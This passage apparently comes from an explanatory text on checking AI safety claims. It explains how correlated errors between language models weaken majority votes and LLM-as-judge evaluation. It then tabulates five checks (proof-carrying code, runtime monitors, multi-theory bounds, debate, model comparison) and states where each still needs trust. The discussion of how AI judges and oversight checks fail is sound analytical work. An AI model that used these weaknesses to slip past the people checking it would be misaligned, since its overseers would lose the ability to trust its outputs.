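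Suppose two models each get a fifth of four-option questions wrong, and whether one gets a question wrong is unrelated to whether the other does. Both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. If they choose wrong answers at random, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, that share rises to about 3.6%. In practice some questions are harder than others, so the models will tend to get the same ones wrong, which raises the share further.

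Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company to judge the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers that differed from their own. Shared errors may also help explain the experiment described earlier, in which most of the formal statements accepted by nine votes from three language models were wrong.

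World models that people write with the help of language models could share omissions in the same way.

### The five checks compared

| Check | What it checks | How small it is | How independent it is | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | A program never leaves its permitted memory or executes an illegal instruction | 803 lines of checker and 1,865 of specification | Anyone can write another checker, but Appel and colleagues had no second specification | The model of the processor, the real chip, and that memory safety is enough |
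| Runtime monitor | Each observed step is one that the model allows | One formula for each pair of readings | Anyone can derive the formula again, but it may depend on the same sensors as the controller | The sensors, the choice of quantities, the fallback and its weaker assumptions |
| Bound over many theories | An action is acceptably safe under every plausible theory | A one-line formula, but a very large search | People with the same data but different priors will get different bounds | That the true theory is on the list, the choice of α, the records of harm, and the estimates |
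| Debate | The point on which two AI systems disagree | A fixed number of human judgements | Other people can judge the same point, but they may share a bias | The judges, the way the question breaks into parts, and an opponent able to find the flaw |
| Comparison of separate models | Two models make the same predictions | A very short program | Weak, since separately written programs and language models both share mistakes | That the models do not share an error or an omission |
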